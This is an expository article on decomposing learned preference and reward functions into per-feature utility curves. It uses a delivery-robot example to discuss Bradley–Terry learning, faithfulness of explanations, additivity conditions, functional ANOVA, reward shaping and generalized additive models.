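# Explaining a learned preference feature by feature, and whether the explanation is faithful to the model

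## What does it mean to split a learned preference into features?

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. Economists use utility functions to describe what people want, and engineers use them to set goals for machines. Few people can write a good one by hand for a complex task, so machine learning researchers often fit one to human choices. People pick the better outcome from each pair they are shown, and a program searches for a utility function that accounts for their picks. When the function is a large neural network, it may predict choices very well and still be unreadable, because it outputs a score without any reasons. One remedy is to split the score into parts, one for each measurable property of the outcome. The explanation of why outcome A beat outcome B is then a list of how much each property counted for or against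 A.

### Utility as a sum of curves

A *state* is an outcome or situation that the model compares with others, and a *feature* is one measurable property of a state, such as the minutes a delivery took. The simplest utility over features, as *Factored Utility*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, sets it out, is a sum with one term per feature:

u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

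A utility of this form is *additive*. Each term depends on a single feature, so one can plot it against that feature's value as a *utility curve*. The form makes the strong and often false assumption that no feature changes the effect of another.

A delivery robot, for example, might learn an additive utility over finished deliveries. The utility has four features: time taken, clearance (the distance the robot kept from pedestrians), noise, and remaining battery charge. State A is a slow, considerate delivery, and state B is a fast, rude one.

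| Feature | Utility curve | State A | State B | Contribution to A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 min: 0; 20 min: −2; 30 min: −5 | 30 min (−5) | 10 min (0) | −5 |
| Clearance | 0.5 m: 0; 1 m: 3; 2 m: 4 | 2 m (4) | 0.5 m (0) | +4 |
| Noise | loud: 0; quiet: 2 | quiet (2) | loud (0) | +2 |
| Battery left | 40%: 0; 60%: 1 | 60% (1) | 40% (0) | +1 |
| Total | | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The last column is the explanation. A feature's *contribution* is the amount it adds to or subtracts from the difference in utility between the two states, and the total difference is the *margin*. A loses 5 points on time and gains 7 on the other three features, so it wins by a margin of 2.

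Contributions are specific to the pair of states being compared. Suppose A is instead compared with a third delivery that took 20 minutes, kept 1 m clear, ran quietly and finished with 60% charge. The third delivery scores 4, so A now loses by 2, dropping 3 points on time and gaining only 1 on clearance. Noise and battery contribute nothing because the two deliveries match on both, though the utility depends on them exactly as much as before.

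The heights of the curves have limited meaning because, as the textbook points out, adding a constant to one term and subtracting it from another leaves the utility unchanged. For example, raising the robot's whole time curve by 5 and lowering its clearance curve by 5 keeps every delivery's score the same, but changes the time value of a 30-minute trip from −5 to 0. Each feature's contribution to a comparison stays the same, since the constant cancels when one state's value is subtracted from another's. This is a good reason to explain comparisons rather than single scores.

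The numbers here are made up, but the features are ordinary. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, lists penalties for running over a time limit and for coming closer to a person than some comfortable distance among the common ingredients of navigation objectives. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) studies a case closer to the delivery robot, in which a simulated robot moves among pedestrians in corridors and doorways, and a learner tries to recover the weights on five features from pairwise comparisons. The comparisons came from a synthetic teacher with known weights, so the experimenters could check the recovered weights against the true ones, which they couldn't do with a human teacher.

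### Learning the curves from comparisons

The usual bridge from choices to utilities is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that one item beats another:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The probability depends only on the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a margin of 5 gives about 0.993. The robot's margin of 2 gives 0.88, so the model predicts that a person will choose A over B about 88 times in 100. The corresponding odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1. Because the margin is a sum, each contribution multiplies the odds by its own factor. Clearance multiplies them by about 55, noise by 7.4 and battery by 2.7, while time divides them by about 148.

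Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer utilities from choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which was better. They then trained a neural network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that is larger when the network gave the person's choice a lower probability. For the delivery robot, the loss is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if they pick B, so the surprising answer changes the curves much more. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points estimates the chance of a win. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people still make some errors even when one clip is clearly better.

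*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of training as logistic regression on differences in reward, the usual term in this literature for a learned utility. It also warns against reading the raw score as an absolute quantity. Adding 100 to every delivery's score would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

A bigger limitation of comparisons is that choosing A over B shows which delivery the person liked better but not why. The person may have chosen A entirely for its clearance or entirely for its noise level, and this one answer fits both explanations. To tell them apart, the learner needs comparisons in which clearance and noise vary separately. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to address the problem by also asking people about individual features. They concede that some preferences can't be broken down this way, since someone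 may prefer a football to a basketball without having any view about bounciness, colour or size.

Chatbots are trained with the same methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's responses, a *reward model* learns from those comparisons to score responses, and further training pushes the language model towards high scores. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, calls the reward model the most safety-critical part of the process, because a language model optimised against wrong preferences adopts them, often in amplified form. Most reward models output only a score. Newer "generative" ones write out criteria and a verdict on each before naming a winner. These verdicts look like an explanation of the choice, but they can become less accurate even as the model gets better at choosing. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not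 Enough*, found that when training rewarded only the final pick, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9% while the accuracy of the criterion-by-criterion verdicts fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Those figures measure agreement with reference judgments derived from human feedback, so they don't prove that the verdicts played no part in the choice.

### A model that is a sum, and a sum fitted to a model

The delivery robot's utility consists only of four curves, so a reader can see the whole calculation by reading them. Many learned utilities aren't built from separate curves. For those, an analyst can collect many of the model's outputs and fit a sum of curves that reproduces them. The fitted sum is a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates another one. Both kinds of explanation look identical on paper, because each shows four curves, four contributions and one margin.

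They can reveal very different things. Suppose a second robot's utility is an opaque network that gives 6 points for 2 m of clearance and ignores noise. In every logged delivery, the robot either kept 2 m away and ran quietly or kept 0.5 m away and ran loudly. A surrogate that gives 4 points for clearance and 2 for quiet matches the network on every delivery in the log, and both give a margin of 2 between A and B. But if a quiet delivery with 2 m of clearance becomes loud and nothing else changes, the surrogate's score drops by 2 while the network's stays the same.

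Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a real-world example with more at stake. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the available data. A surrogate could therefore imitate such a model quite accurately with a rule about race, and give a defendant a false explanation of the prediction. Rudin recommends building models that people can read in the first place, and reports that on structured data with meaningful features this usually loses little or no accuracy.

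The advice does not suit every learned utility. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that readable forms such as decision trees can hurt performance, so it explains rewards after training instead. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Rudin is mostly discussing problems whose data come as a table of meaningful columns, like the robot's four features, and a reward model that reads raw text has no such table. Even when a readable model is available, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) say in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. For example, the delivery robot's clearance curve may be easy to read, but if the clearance figure comes from a camera system that misjudges distance, a reader will misunderstand what the curve rewards.

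### The person, the utility and the policy

A statement such as "clearance counted for 4 points" could describe the person whose choices trained the robot, the learned utility, or the *policy*, the rule by which the robot picks its actions from moment to moment. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) similarly sorts the method's failures into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the policy. The curves in the table describe the learned utility, so claims about the person or the policy need further evidence.

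Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show that the learned utility can differ greatly from the preference behind it. In one task, a simulated robot feeds a patient with a spoon. They generated preferences from a known true reward and trained on 52,326 of them. The learned reward predicted held-out preferences with 97.6% accuracy. But in nearly all the training examples the spoon approached from the front, and the learned reward used the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. Both measures improve as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, but the signed difference keeps improving after the spoon passes the mouth, so the learned reward favoured moving the spoon behind the patient's head over feeding the patient. A policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 60%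 of the time, against 99% for one trained on the true reward, yet the learned reward scored the worse policy more than twice as high (277 against 124).

A correct decomposition of that reward would show credit for carrying the spoon past the mouth. It would be faithful to the learned utility but a terrible description of what the patient wants. The delivery robot could have a milder version of this problem. Perhaps the people who compared deliveries never cared about the battery but liked gentle driving, which happened to save charge. The +1 for battery would then accurately describe the learned utility, but that utility would misrepresent their preferences.

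Behaviour is a poor guide to the utility underneath it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward for a small grid world in which an agent should reach a goal block. The learned reward gave a high score whenever no goal block was visible, which is normally the case when the agent is standing on it. When they deleted the goal from the picture, the score was still near 1. Policies trained on this reward nevertheless earned almost the same returns as policies trained on the true one, even in a changed world with two goals, so watching the agent would not have revealed the flaw. Conversely, when a trained policy behaves badly, it is unclear whether the reward or the training is at fault, as Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. They add that many different rewards lead to the same best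 policy, so even perfect knowledge of the behaviour would not determine the utility curves.

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, separate explanations in "feature space", which present features and weights, from those in "policy space", which present demonstrations of behaviour. Either kind could help a person spot a gap in what a robot has learned and teach it better. They caution that someone who understands every weight may still be unable to work out what the robot will do. The same limit applies to the table above, because the utility ranks A over B, but whether the robot can find a route that produces A depends on its policy.

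### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. A split into features is faithful if the contributions correctly represent what the utility depends on. Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people, but faithfulness is hard to measure because someone who could see whether an explanation matched the model would hardly need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can only test it through proxies that rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be strictly faithful everywhere and would rather ask how faithful it is, for which models and which inputs. They think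 the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge trusts a convincing but wrong account of a prediction about reoffending.

That worst case is a practical danger for anyone who has to check a learned objective before a policy trains on it. Optimisation pushes a policy toward high-scoring states, including states unlike anything in the comparisons, and Tien and colleagues found that it drove their policies into such states. With the robot whose network ignores noise, an inspector who worries about noise reads the surrogate, sees 2 points for quiet, and approves the objective. But the objective doesn't reward the trained robot for being quiet, so it will be loud whenever loudness saves a minute. With the feeding robot, by contrast, a faithful list would have shown credit for moving the spoon past the patient's mouth, and an inspector who saw something so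 absurd would have known to stop before any training began.

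## When can a utility be written as a sum of per-feature curves?

The delivery robot's utility is a sum because its designer defined it that way. Human preferences, and a neural network trained on them, may not have this form. If noise bothers people only when the robot passes close by, no single noise curve is right for every delivery, so contributions read off such a curve will sometimes be wrong. In the 1960s, economists and psychologists worked out which preferences a sum can represent. Their conditions involve only choices, so one can test them without knowing the utility.

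### Conditions on the choices

A ≽ B means that a person likes A at least as much as B. An additive utility represents the person's preferences if A ≽ B exactly when A's sum is at least as large as B's. *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2003) points out that any numerical score requires that the person can rank every pair and that the rankings never run in a circle. For the score to be a sum, the preferences must satisfy further conditions.

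The extra requirement is *mutual preferential independence*. Pick any group of features and write a state as (x, z), where x lists the values of the features in the group and z lists the values of all the others. The group is preferentially independent if

(x, z) ≽ (y, z) for some z implies (x, z′) ≽ (y, z′) for every z′.

Preferences are mutually independent when the features on which two states have the same values never affect which state the person prefers, whichever features those are. Any sum of per-feature curves meets this condition, because the shared values add the same amount to both totals and cancel. The condition is also sufficient if at least three features matter and preferences vary continuously with them. The classic proof is in Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (2013, first published in 1960). Wakker's *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach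 to Additive Representations* (1988) later removed one of its technical assumptions. The usual reference in decision analysis is Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook.

Some violations are easy to spot. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so their preference between the wines depends on the main course. Other violations are harder to spot. Suppose a customer always prefers a delivery to be faster, quieter and further from pedestrians, other things equal. To save ten minutes, the customer would let a loud robot pass people at 0.5 m, since they can hear it coming, but would not let a quiet one do so. Each feature passes the test on its own, but time and clearance fail it as a pair, so an analyst who tested the features one at a time would miss the problem.

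With only two features, independence is too weak to guarantee a sum. The missing condition is *double cancellation*, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey used in their 1964 theory of conjoint measurement. For values a, b and c of the first feature and s, t and v of the second:

if (a, t) ≽ (b, s) and (b, v) ≽ (c, t), then (a, v) ≽ (c, s).

For example, take a robot whose deliveries differ only in time and clearance, and a person who ranks nine of them from 1 (best) to 9 (worst):

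| Clearance | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 m | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 m | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The ranking looks sensible. Faster is better in every row, and more clearance is better in every column. But no time curve f and clearance curve g can reproduce it. The person ranks (30 min, 1 m) above (20 min, 0.5 m), and (20 min, 2 m) above (10 min, 1 m), so the curves would have to satisfy

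f(30) + g(1) > f(20) + g(0.5)

f(20) + g(2) > f(10) + g(1)

Adding the two lines and cancelling f(20) and g(1) leaves f(30) + g(2) > f(10) + g(0.5). The 30-minute delivery at 2 m should therefore rank above the 10-minute delivery at 0.5 m, but the person ranks it sixth and the faster one fourth.

These theorems assume features that vary continuously, but a real log contains a finite number of deliveries. Wakker notes that the exact conditions for finite sets form an infinite sequence, with no straightforward way to test them all. For any particular list of comparisons, though, a linear-programming solver can check whether any curve heights satisfy all of them, because each comparison is an inequality between sums of heights, as above. People also make mistakes in their answers, so one violation proves little, but if the same violation kept recurring, it would be good evidence of an interaction.

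### How far the curves can move

Suppose an additive utility does exist. Under the same continuity conditions, any other additive utility with the same ranking must have curves of the form

fᵢ*(xᵢ) = α fᵢ(xᵢ) + βᵢ

where α is a positive number shared by all the features and each feature has its own constant βᵢ. So each curve can slide up or down separately, but they can only stretch together. Sliding leaves every comparison alone, but it can turn a feature's score for a single state from positive to negative, as happens to noise when the robot's time curve goes up by 5 and its noise curve down by 5:

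| Feature | A, original | A, shifted | B, original | B, shifted | A minus B, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Clearance | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Noise | 2 | −3 | 0 | −5 | +2 |
| Battery left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

Noise is one of A's strengths in the original version and its only negative entry in the shifted one, so a claim like "quiet running earned this delivery 2 points" depends on the choice of zero point.

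The stretch α is also arbitrary if one knows only which state a person prefers. Under the Bradley–Terry model it is no longer arbitrary, because the model turns margins into probabilities. Doubling every curve would raise the predicted chance of choosing A over B from 0.88 to 0.98, and with enough observed choices one could tell which figure is right.

One can also choose a convention, such as the *canonical form* described in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Each feature's worst value scores 0 and its best scores 1, and these scores are multiplied by weights that sum to 1. The robot's curves span 5, 4, 2 and 1 points, or 12 in all, so the weights are about 0.42 for time, 0.33 for clearance, 0.17 for noise and 0.08 for battery. A's margin over B becomes 2/12, and one must multiply it by 12 before using Bradley–Terry. The weights also depend on the range of values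 considered. If no delivery ever took longer than 20 minutes, the time curve would span only 2 points and its weight would fall to 0.22, even with the same preferences.

The curves can't be bent because a person's indifferences determine their shape. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain how, by measuring one feature in steps of another. Here the unit can be the step from a 20-minute delivery to a 10-minute one. If straight lines join the points of the robot's clearance curve, a 20-minute delivery at about 0.83 m is exactly as good as a 10-minute one at 0.5 m, and a 20-minute delivery at 2 m is as good as a 10-minute one at 0.83 m. Both increases in clearance are worth 2 points, so the first 33 cm of extra clearance counts for as much as the next 117 cm.

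A few comparisons determine the curves much less precisely. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with five rods, where someone knows only how certain single rods and joined pairs rank by length. Lengths of 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 fit the ranking, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. In the first set, the second and third rods joined together are as long as the first and fourth joined together, but in the second set they are longer. Different curves can likewise fit the same small log of deliveries, and they can differ in their contributions as well as their heights.

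### Matching the order and matching the margins

Whether a utility counts as additive depends on how much we can learn about it from choices. Suppose two features have positive values x and y, and the utility is their product, xy. The product can't be written as a sum of per-feature curves, but its logarithm can, since log(xy) = log x + log y. The logarithm rises whenever the product does, so both utilities rank every pair of states the same way. If someone always chose the better state, we couldn't tell from their choices which of the two utilities they had.

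Bradley–Terry choices do give a clue, because the probabilities depend on the size of the margin:

| Comparison of (x, y) | Margin in xy | Probability | Margin in log x + log y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) over (1, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| (2, 10) over (1, 10) | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

If people choose the first state two times in three in both rows, the logarithmic sum is right and the features don't interact. If they almost always choose it in the second row, the product is right, and no pair of curves can reproduce their choices.

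Additive margins require *difference independence*, which means that improving one feature adds the same amount of utility whatever the values of the others:

u(x, z) − u(y, z) = u(x, z′) − u(y, z′) for every z and z′.

*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) argues that an analyst needs more than mutual preferential independence. Its main example is a person who values a life as q × √l × u(c), where q is quality of health, l is years lived and c is yearly consumption. These preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence, and the logarithm of the formula is a sum. If an analyst asks which level of health is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, because the person's valuation is proportional to q. But the additive curve for health is log q, and its halfway point is 0.447. An analyst who draws the curves from the natural answers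 and adds them up gets a utility that can rank lives in the wrong order.

Some economists distrust talk of how strong a preference is. Smith and Dyer quote Mark Machina, who would "respond to this question by asking what it meant". Bradley–Terry gives strength a meaning by assuming that people choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger. This assumption can fail. Almost everyone would take $5.01 over $5.00 every time, though almost nobody cares much about a cent. An explanation relies on the assumption if it presents contributions as measures of how much a person cares. Explaining the trained model doesn't require it, because the model outputs u directly and we can subtract one score from another.

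That makes difference independence easy to check in a model, by scoring four deliveries that combine two clearances with two noise levels and seeing whether quiet running adds the same amount at both clearances. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls two feature values *complements* if having both is worth more than the sum of each alone, like a flight and a hotel for the same day. They are *substitutes* if having both is worth less, like two outings on one day for someone who would enjoy only one. Under an additive utility, feature values are neither complements nor substitutes.

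Sometimes a better choice of features removes the interaction. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe someone who likes pizza more than steak but would rather not eat pizza two days running. Today's meal and tomorrow's meal interact, and some decision analysts recommend making variety a separate feature. Similarly, if people's dislike of a delivery robot's noise depends only on how loud it is when it reaches them, then noise and clearance interact, but the sound level at the pedestrian's ear may need only one curve. The new features have to be ones that the reader of the explanation understands, because a single feature called "overall quality", set equal to the utility, would make the model additive without explaining anything.

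### Terms for groups of features

If no sensible redescription works, a *generalized additive* utility allows each term to depend on a small group of features. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, imagine a car buyer who wants a Ferrari in red but a Porsche in blue, and who wants black seats in a red car but white seats in a blue one. Neither body colour nor seat colour can have a curve of its own, but the utility still splits:

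u = u₁(make, body colour) + u₂(body colour, seat colour)

The groups overlap because both include body colour. Engel and Wellman (2008) use the overlap to distinguish this form from a fully additive one, whose groups share no features. One can also draw the structure as a network, with a dot for each feature and lines between the features that interact. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus, 2013) shows that such a network can represent exactly which features are additively independent of which others, with the remaining features held fixed.

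When feature groups overlap, their contributions are less uniquely determined than those of separate curves. If we add 3 points for red to u₁ and subtract 3 points for red from u₂, every car keeps its score. But when a red car is compared with a blue one, u₁ now contributes 3 more to the margin and u₂ contributes 3 less. The contributions of overlapping groups are therefore arbitrary even in a comparison, unless another rule fixes them.

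The *functional ANOVA decomposition*, named after the analysis of variance in statistics, provides such a rule. It starts with the average utility over all states, f₀, and then defines

fᵢ(xᵢ) = (average of u with feature i held at xᵢ) − f₀

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (average of u with both features held) − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

and so on for larger groups. Each term contains only what the smaller terms leave unexplained, and for a given way of averaging there is exactly one such decomposition. Suppose a robot's utility has this joint term for clearance and noise:

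| Clearance | Loud | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0 | 4 |
| 2 m | 6 | 6 |

Noise affects the utility at 0.5 m but not at 2 m. The average utility is 4. The clearance curve is −2 at 0.5 m and +2 at 2 m, and the noise curve is −1 for loud and +1 for quiet. The interaction term is −1 for a loud pass at 0.5 m and for a quiet pass at 2 m, and +1 for the other two combinations.

In the comparison of A (2 m, quiet) with B (0.5 m, loud), clearance contributes +4, noise +2 and the interaction 0. Clearance and noise contribute the same amounts for the original additive robot, so a reader of this one explanation couldn't tell the two robots apart. They differ when a robot at 2 m switches from quiet to loud. The additive robot's score falls by 2, while the score of the robot with the interaction stays the same, because noise contributes −2 and the interaction +2. A list that left out the interaction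 term would wrongly show that second score falling by 2.

The averages in this example treat all four combinations as equally common. If nine deliveries in ten passed at 2 m, with loud and quiet still equally likely at each distance, the noise contribution to A over B would drop from 2 to 0.4 and the interaction would rise from 0 to 1.6, even though the utility would be the same. Choosing an average is even harder when features are correlated. Attribution methods that don't report an interaction term also need some rule for dividing its value among the features.

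Herin and colleagues built a method that learns which groups of features need a term in the utility. It gives every possible group a candidate term, fits all the terms together to people's overall ratings, and penalises their total weight so that most drop to zero. They construct each candidate to average zero over every feature in its group, which makes the surviving terms an ANOVA decomposition. The method learns from ratings, though they expect it to be easy to extend to pairwise choices. A harder problem is that the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of features, from 1,023 for ten features to more than a billion for thirty.

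In one test the true utility was the sum of six features plus 1,000 times their product. From 70 noisy ratings, the method reached an average error of 0.0065, against 0.038 for an additive model. Models that included every group of up to two, three or four features did worse than the additive one, so adding interactions without selecting among them didn't help. But in tests with ten features and interactions among up to four of them, about a fifth of the groups the method selected were not in the true utility. These mistakes matter more for explanation than for prediction, because a model that predicts accurately may still include an interaction that isn't in people's preferences.

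Results on real data were mixed. Using groups instead of separate curves reduced the average error from 0.20 to 0.05 for ratings of job candidates' profiles, and from 0.23 to 0.12 for ratings of lecturers. On four other data sets, the error with separate curves was within 0.005 of the more flexible model's, though two of those data sets record processor performance and fuel consumption rather than preferences. Since separate curves can do almost as well as the more flexible model or much worse, a sensible first check is to fit both and compare their errors.

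### Rewards earned along the way

So far each state has been a finished delivery with a single score. Many learned rewards instead give points at every step, and a policy tries to maximise the total, usually after multiplying later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Jenner and Gleave's remark that many rewards lead to the same best policy has a precise form here. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell studied *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, add

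F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Over a whole journey, each potential along the way enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. If the potential at the end is zero, the only one left belongs to the starting state, which the robot can't change. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any added term not of this form, there is some environment in which adding it changes which policies are best.

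Suppose the customer is 500 m away, there is no discounting, and the potential is minus the remaining distance in metres divided by 100. The robot now earns an extra point for every 100 m it gets closer and loses a point for every 100 m it moves away. A direct route earns 5 extra points. A route that goes from 500 m to 400 m, back to 450 m and then to the door earns 1 − 0.5 + 4.5, which is also 5. An accurate explanation of the shaped reward would include a steep curve for distance and an accurate explanation of the original reward would not, even though the best routes are the same under both rewards.

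Skalse and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), worked out what unlimited data of different kinds could reveal about a reward. One kind comes from a policy that picks better actions more often, in proportions that depend on how much better they are. Even if we know such a policy completely, the reward could still differ by potential shaping, or in how it is spread over an action's possible results, as long as the average for that action stays the same.

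Comparing complete deliveries from the same starting point can't detect the shaping in the example either, because the shaping adds 5 points to each. Comparing short clips can, because the clips can start and end at different distances from the door. Suppose the original reward gives equal scores to a clip in which the robot moves from 500 m to 400 m and one in which it stands still. Under Bradley–Terry, the original reward implies an even split, while the shaped reward implies that 73% of people will choose the moving robot. Christiano and colleagues also showed people short clips. But inferring the reward from these choices works only if people judge each clip by the reward earned within it. If someone picks the moving robot because it will reach the door sooner, they are judging what happens after the clip, and a model trained on such answers will learn a distance curve that isn't part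 of the person's goal.

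## How are utility curves obtained from a learned model?

An engineer can get utility curves by training a model that is a sum of curves, or by training any model and extracting curves from it afterwards. There are several ways to extract curves, and they can give different results for the same model.

An example shows how much the methods can disagree. Suppose a customer values a delivery only if the parcel arrives on time and undamaged. Let x be 1 if the parcel is on time and 0 if it is late, and let y be 1 if it is undamaged and 0 if it is damaged, with all four combinations equally common. The utility u is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 everywhere else, so it averages 1/4. Depending on the method, punctuality's credit for the utility at (1, 1) can be anything from 0 to 1.

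### Training a sum of curves

The simplest built-in curves come from a linear reward, a weighted sum of features that an engineer writes by hand. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) used one for a simulated car, with features for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. Each feature can itself be nonlinear. For example, the speed feature is −(v − 1)², where v is the car's speed, so its utility curve is a parabola that peaks at the target speed of 1. The engineer chooses the shape of each curve, and training only sets the weight that scales it.

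A *generalized additive model* learns the shapes as well. It is an additive utility plus a constant, f₀. Some versions build each curve from splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly, and others from many small decision trees that each test one feature. A *neural additive model* uses a separate small neural network for each feature. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) points out that plots of the curves describe exactly how such a model computes a prediction. One can add terms for pairs of features, but these need heat maps, which are harder to read than curves.

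To train any of these models on comparisons, one minimises the cross-entropy loss over all the pairs:

loss = −Σ log σ( [f₁(a₁) − f₁(b₁)] + … + [fₙ(aₙ) − fₙ(bₙ)] )

Here a is the state the person chose, b is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the margin into a Bradley–Terry probability. The constant f₀ cancels, as would any constant added to a curve, so a common convention is to shift each curve to average 0 over the training data.

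The loss also determines how a single answer changes the curves. Suppose each curve has an adjustable value for each level of its feature, and a person picks the slow, considerate delivery A over the fast, rude delivery B. The model gave this choice a probability of 0.88. One training step raises A's value on every curve by 0.12 times the step size and lowers B's value on every curve by the same amount. If the person had picked B, the changes would have been 0.88 times the step size, in the opposite direction. All four curves move equally because one answer doesn't show which feature decided the choice.

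An additive model can't represent a customer who values a parcel only if it is both on time and undamaged. If the customer's choices follow Bradley–Terry with utility u, and every pair appears equally often, the best additive fit gives about 0.48 points for punctuality and 0.48 for an undamaged parcel. It therefore predicts that a late, undamaged parcel will beat a late, damaged one 62% of the time, although the customer is indifferent between them. The two utility curves describe the additive model exactly, even though the model mispredicts the customer's choices.

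A tree-structured reward can represent this customer's preferences. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn a tree of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. Each path ends in a leaf with a reward. Three leaves are enough here: 0 for late deliveries, 0 for on-time deliveries with damage and 1 for on-time deliveries without it. The tree gives rules rather than one curve per feature. The order of its tests means little, because a tree that tests for damage first can give the same scores.

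Bewley and Lecue apply the method to whole journeys made of many time steps. They first use least squares to estimate a score for each journey from the comparisons. They then divide each journey's score equally among its steps, which they argue is the least demanding assumption because nobody knows in advance which steps produced the score. The reward of each leaf is the average share of the steps that fall in it. The program grows the tree by repeatedly making the split that most reduces the remaining error.

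Assuming that every step contributes equally to a trip's score can greatly understate how bad some steps are, though. Suppose two trips last 10 steps each. The first scores 5 and stays 2 m from pedestrians throughout. The second scores −5 and spends 8 steps at 2 m and 2 steps brushing past someone. Rewards of 0.5 for a distant step and −4.5 for a close one would exactly explain both scores. Equal division instead gives the close steps −0.5 and the distant ones about 0.06, so the close pass looks only slightly bad.

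### Adding a feature that nobody designed

Hand-made lists of features leave things out, so Katz and colleagues added the output of a neural network to their driving reward as an extra feature. The network's inputs were the car's position across the road, its distance from the other car, its heading and its speed. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of trajectories for training and validation, and another 75 for testing. The extra feature improved prediction accuracy for 14 of them, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-made list already predicted best. The hand-made list had also produced almost the same ideal trajectory for nearly everyone, and adding the extra feature revealed some differences between drivers.

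However, nobody can draw the new feature as a curve. Katz and colleagues could plot only slices of it, changing one or two inputs while holding the others fixed. For one driver, the feature peaked when the car pointed straight down the road, and fell near the other car and outside the lanes. It partly overlapped with the existing hand-made features for heading, collision avoidance and lane keeping.

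The hand-made curves also become harder to trust. For some drivers, the neural feature favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-made heading feature cancelled this out. Someone who read only the weights would think that these drivers cared unusually strongly about driving straight. In the parcel example, we can write the utility as w·x + n(x, y), where n is a free feature. Any weight w then gives the right scores with a suitable n, such as n = xy for w = 0 or n = xy − x for w = 1. The weight on punctuality therefore means nothing unless a further rule, such as the averaging in functional ANOVA, determines how much of the utility belongs to x alone.

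### Equally accurate models with different curves

Even a purely additive model doesn't guarantee one set of curves. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained additive models with several algorithms on ten data sets. Four of the algorithms were about equally accurate, with average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

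Their curves disagreed much more. On records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, one model showed almost no effect of race on the risk of reoffending, while two others showed a clear effect. Those two disagreed about length of stay, which had no effect in one model and steadily raised the risk in the other. All three models had AUCs between 74.2% and 74.5%, so accuracy was no help in deciding which curve to believe.

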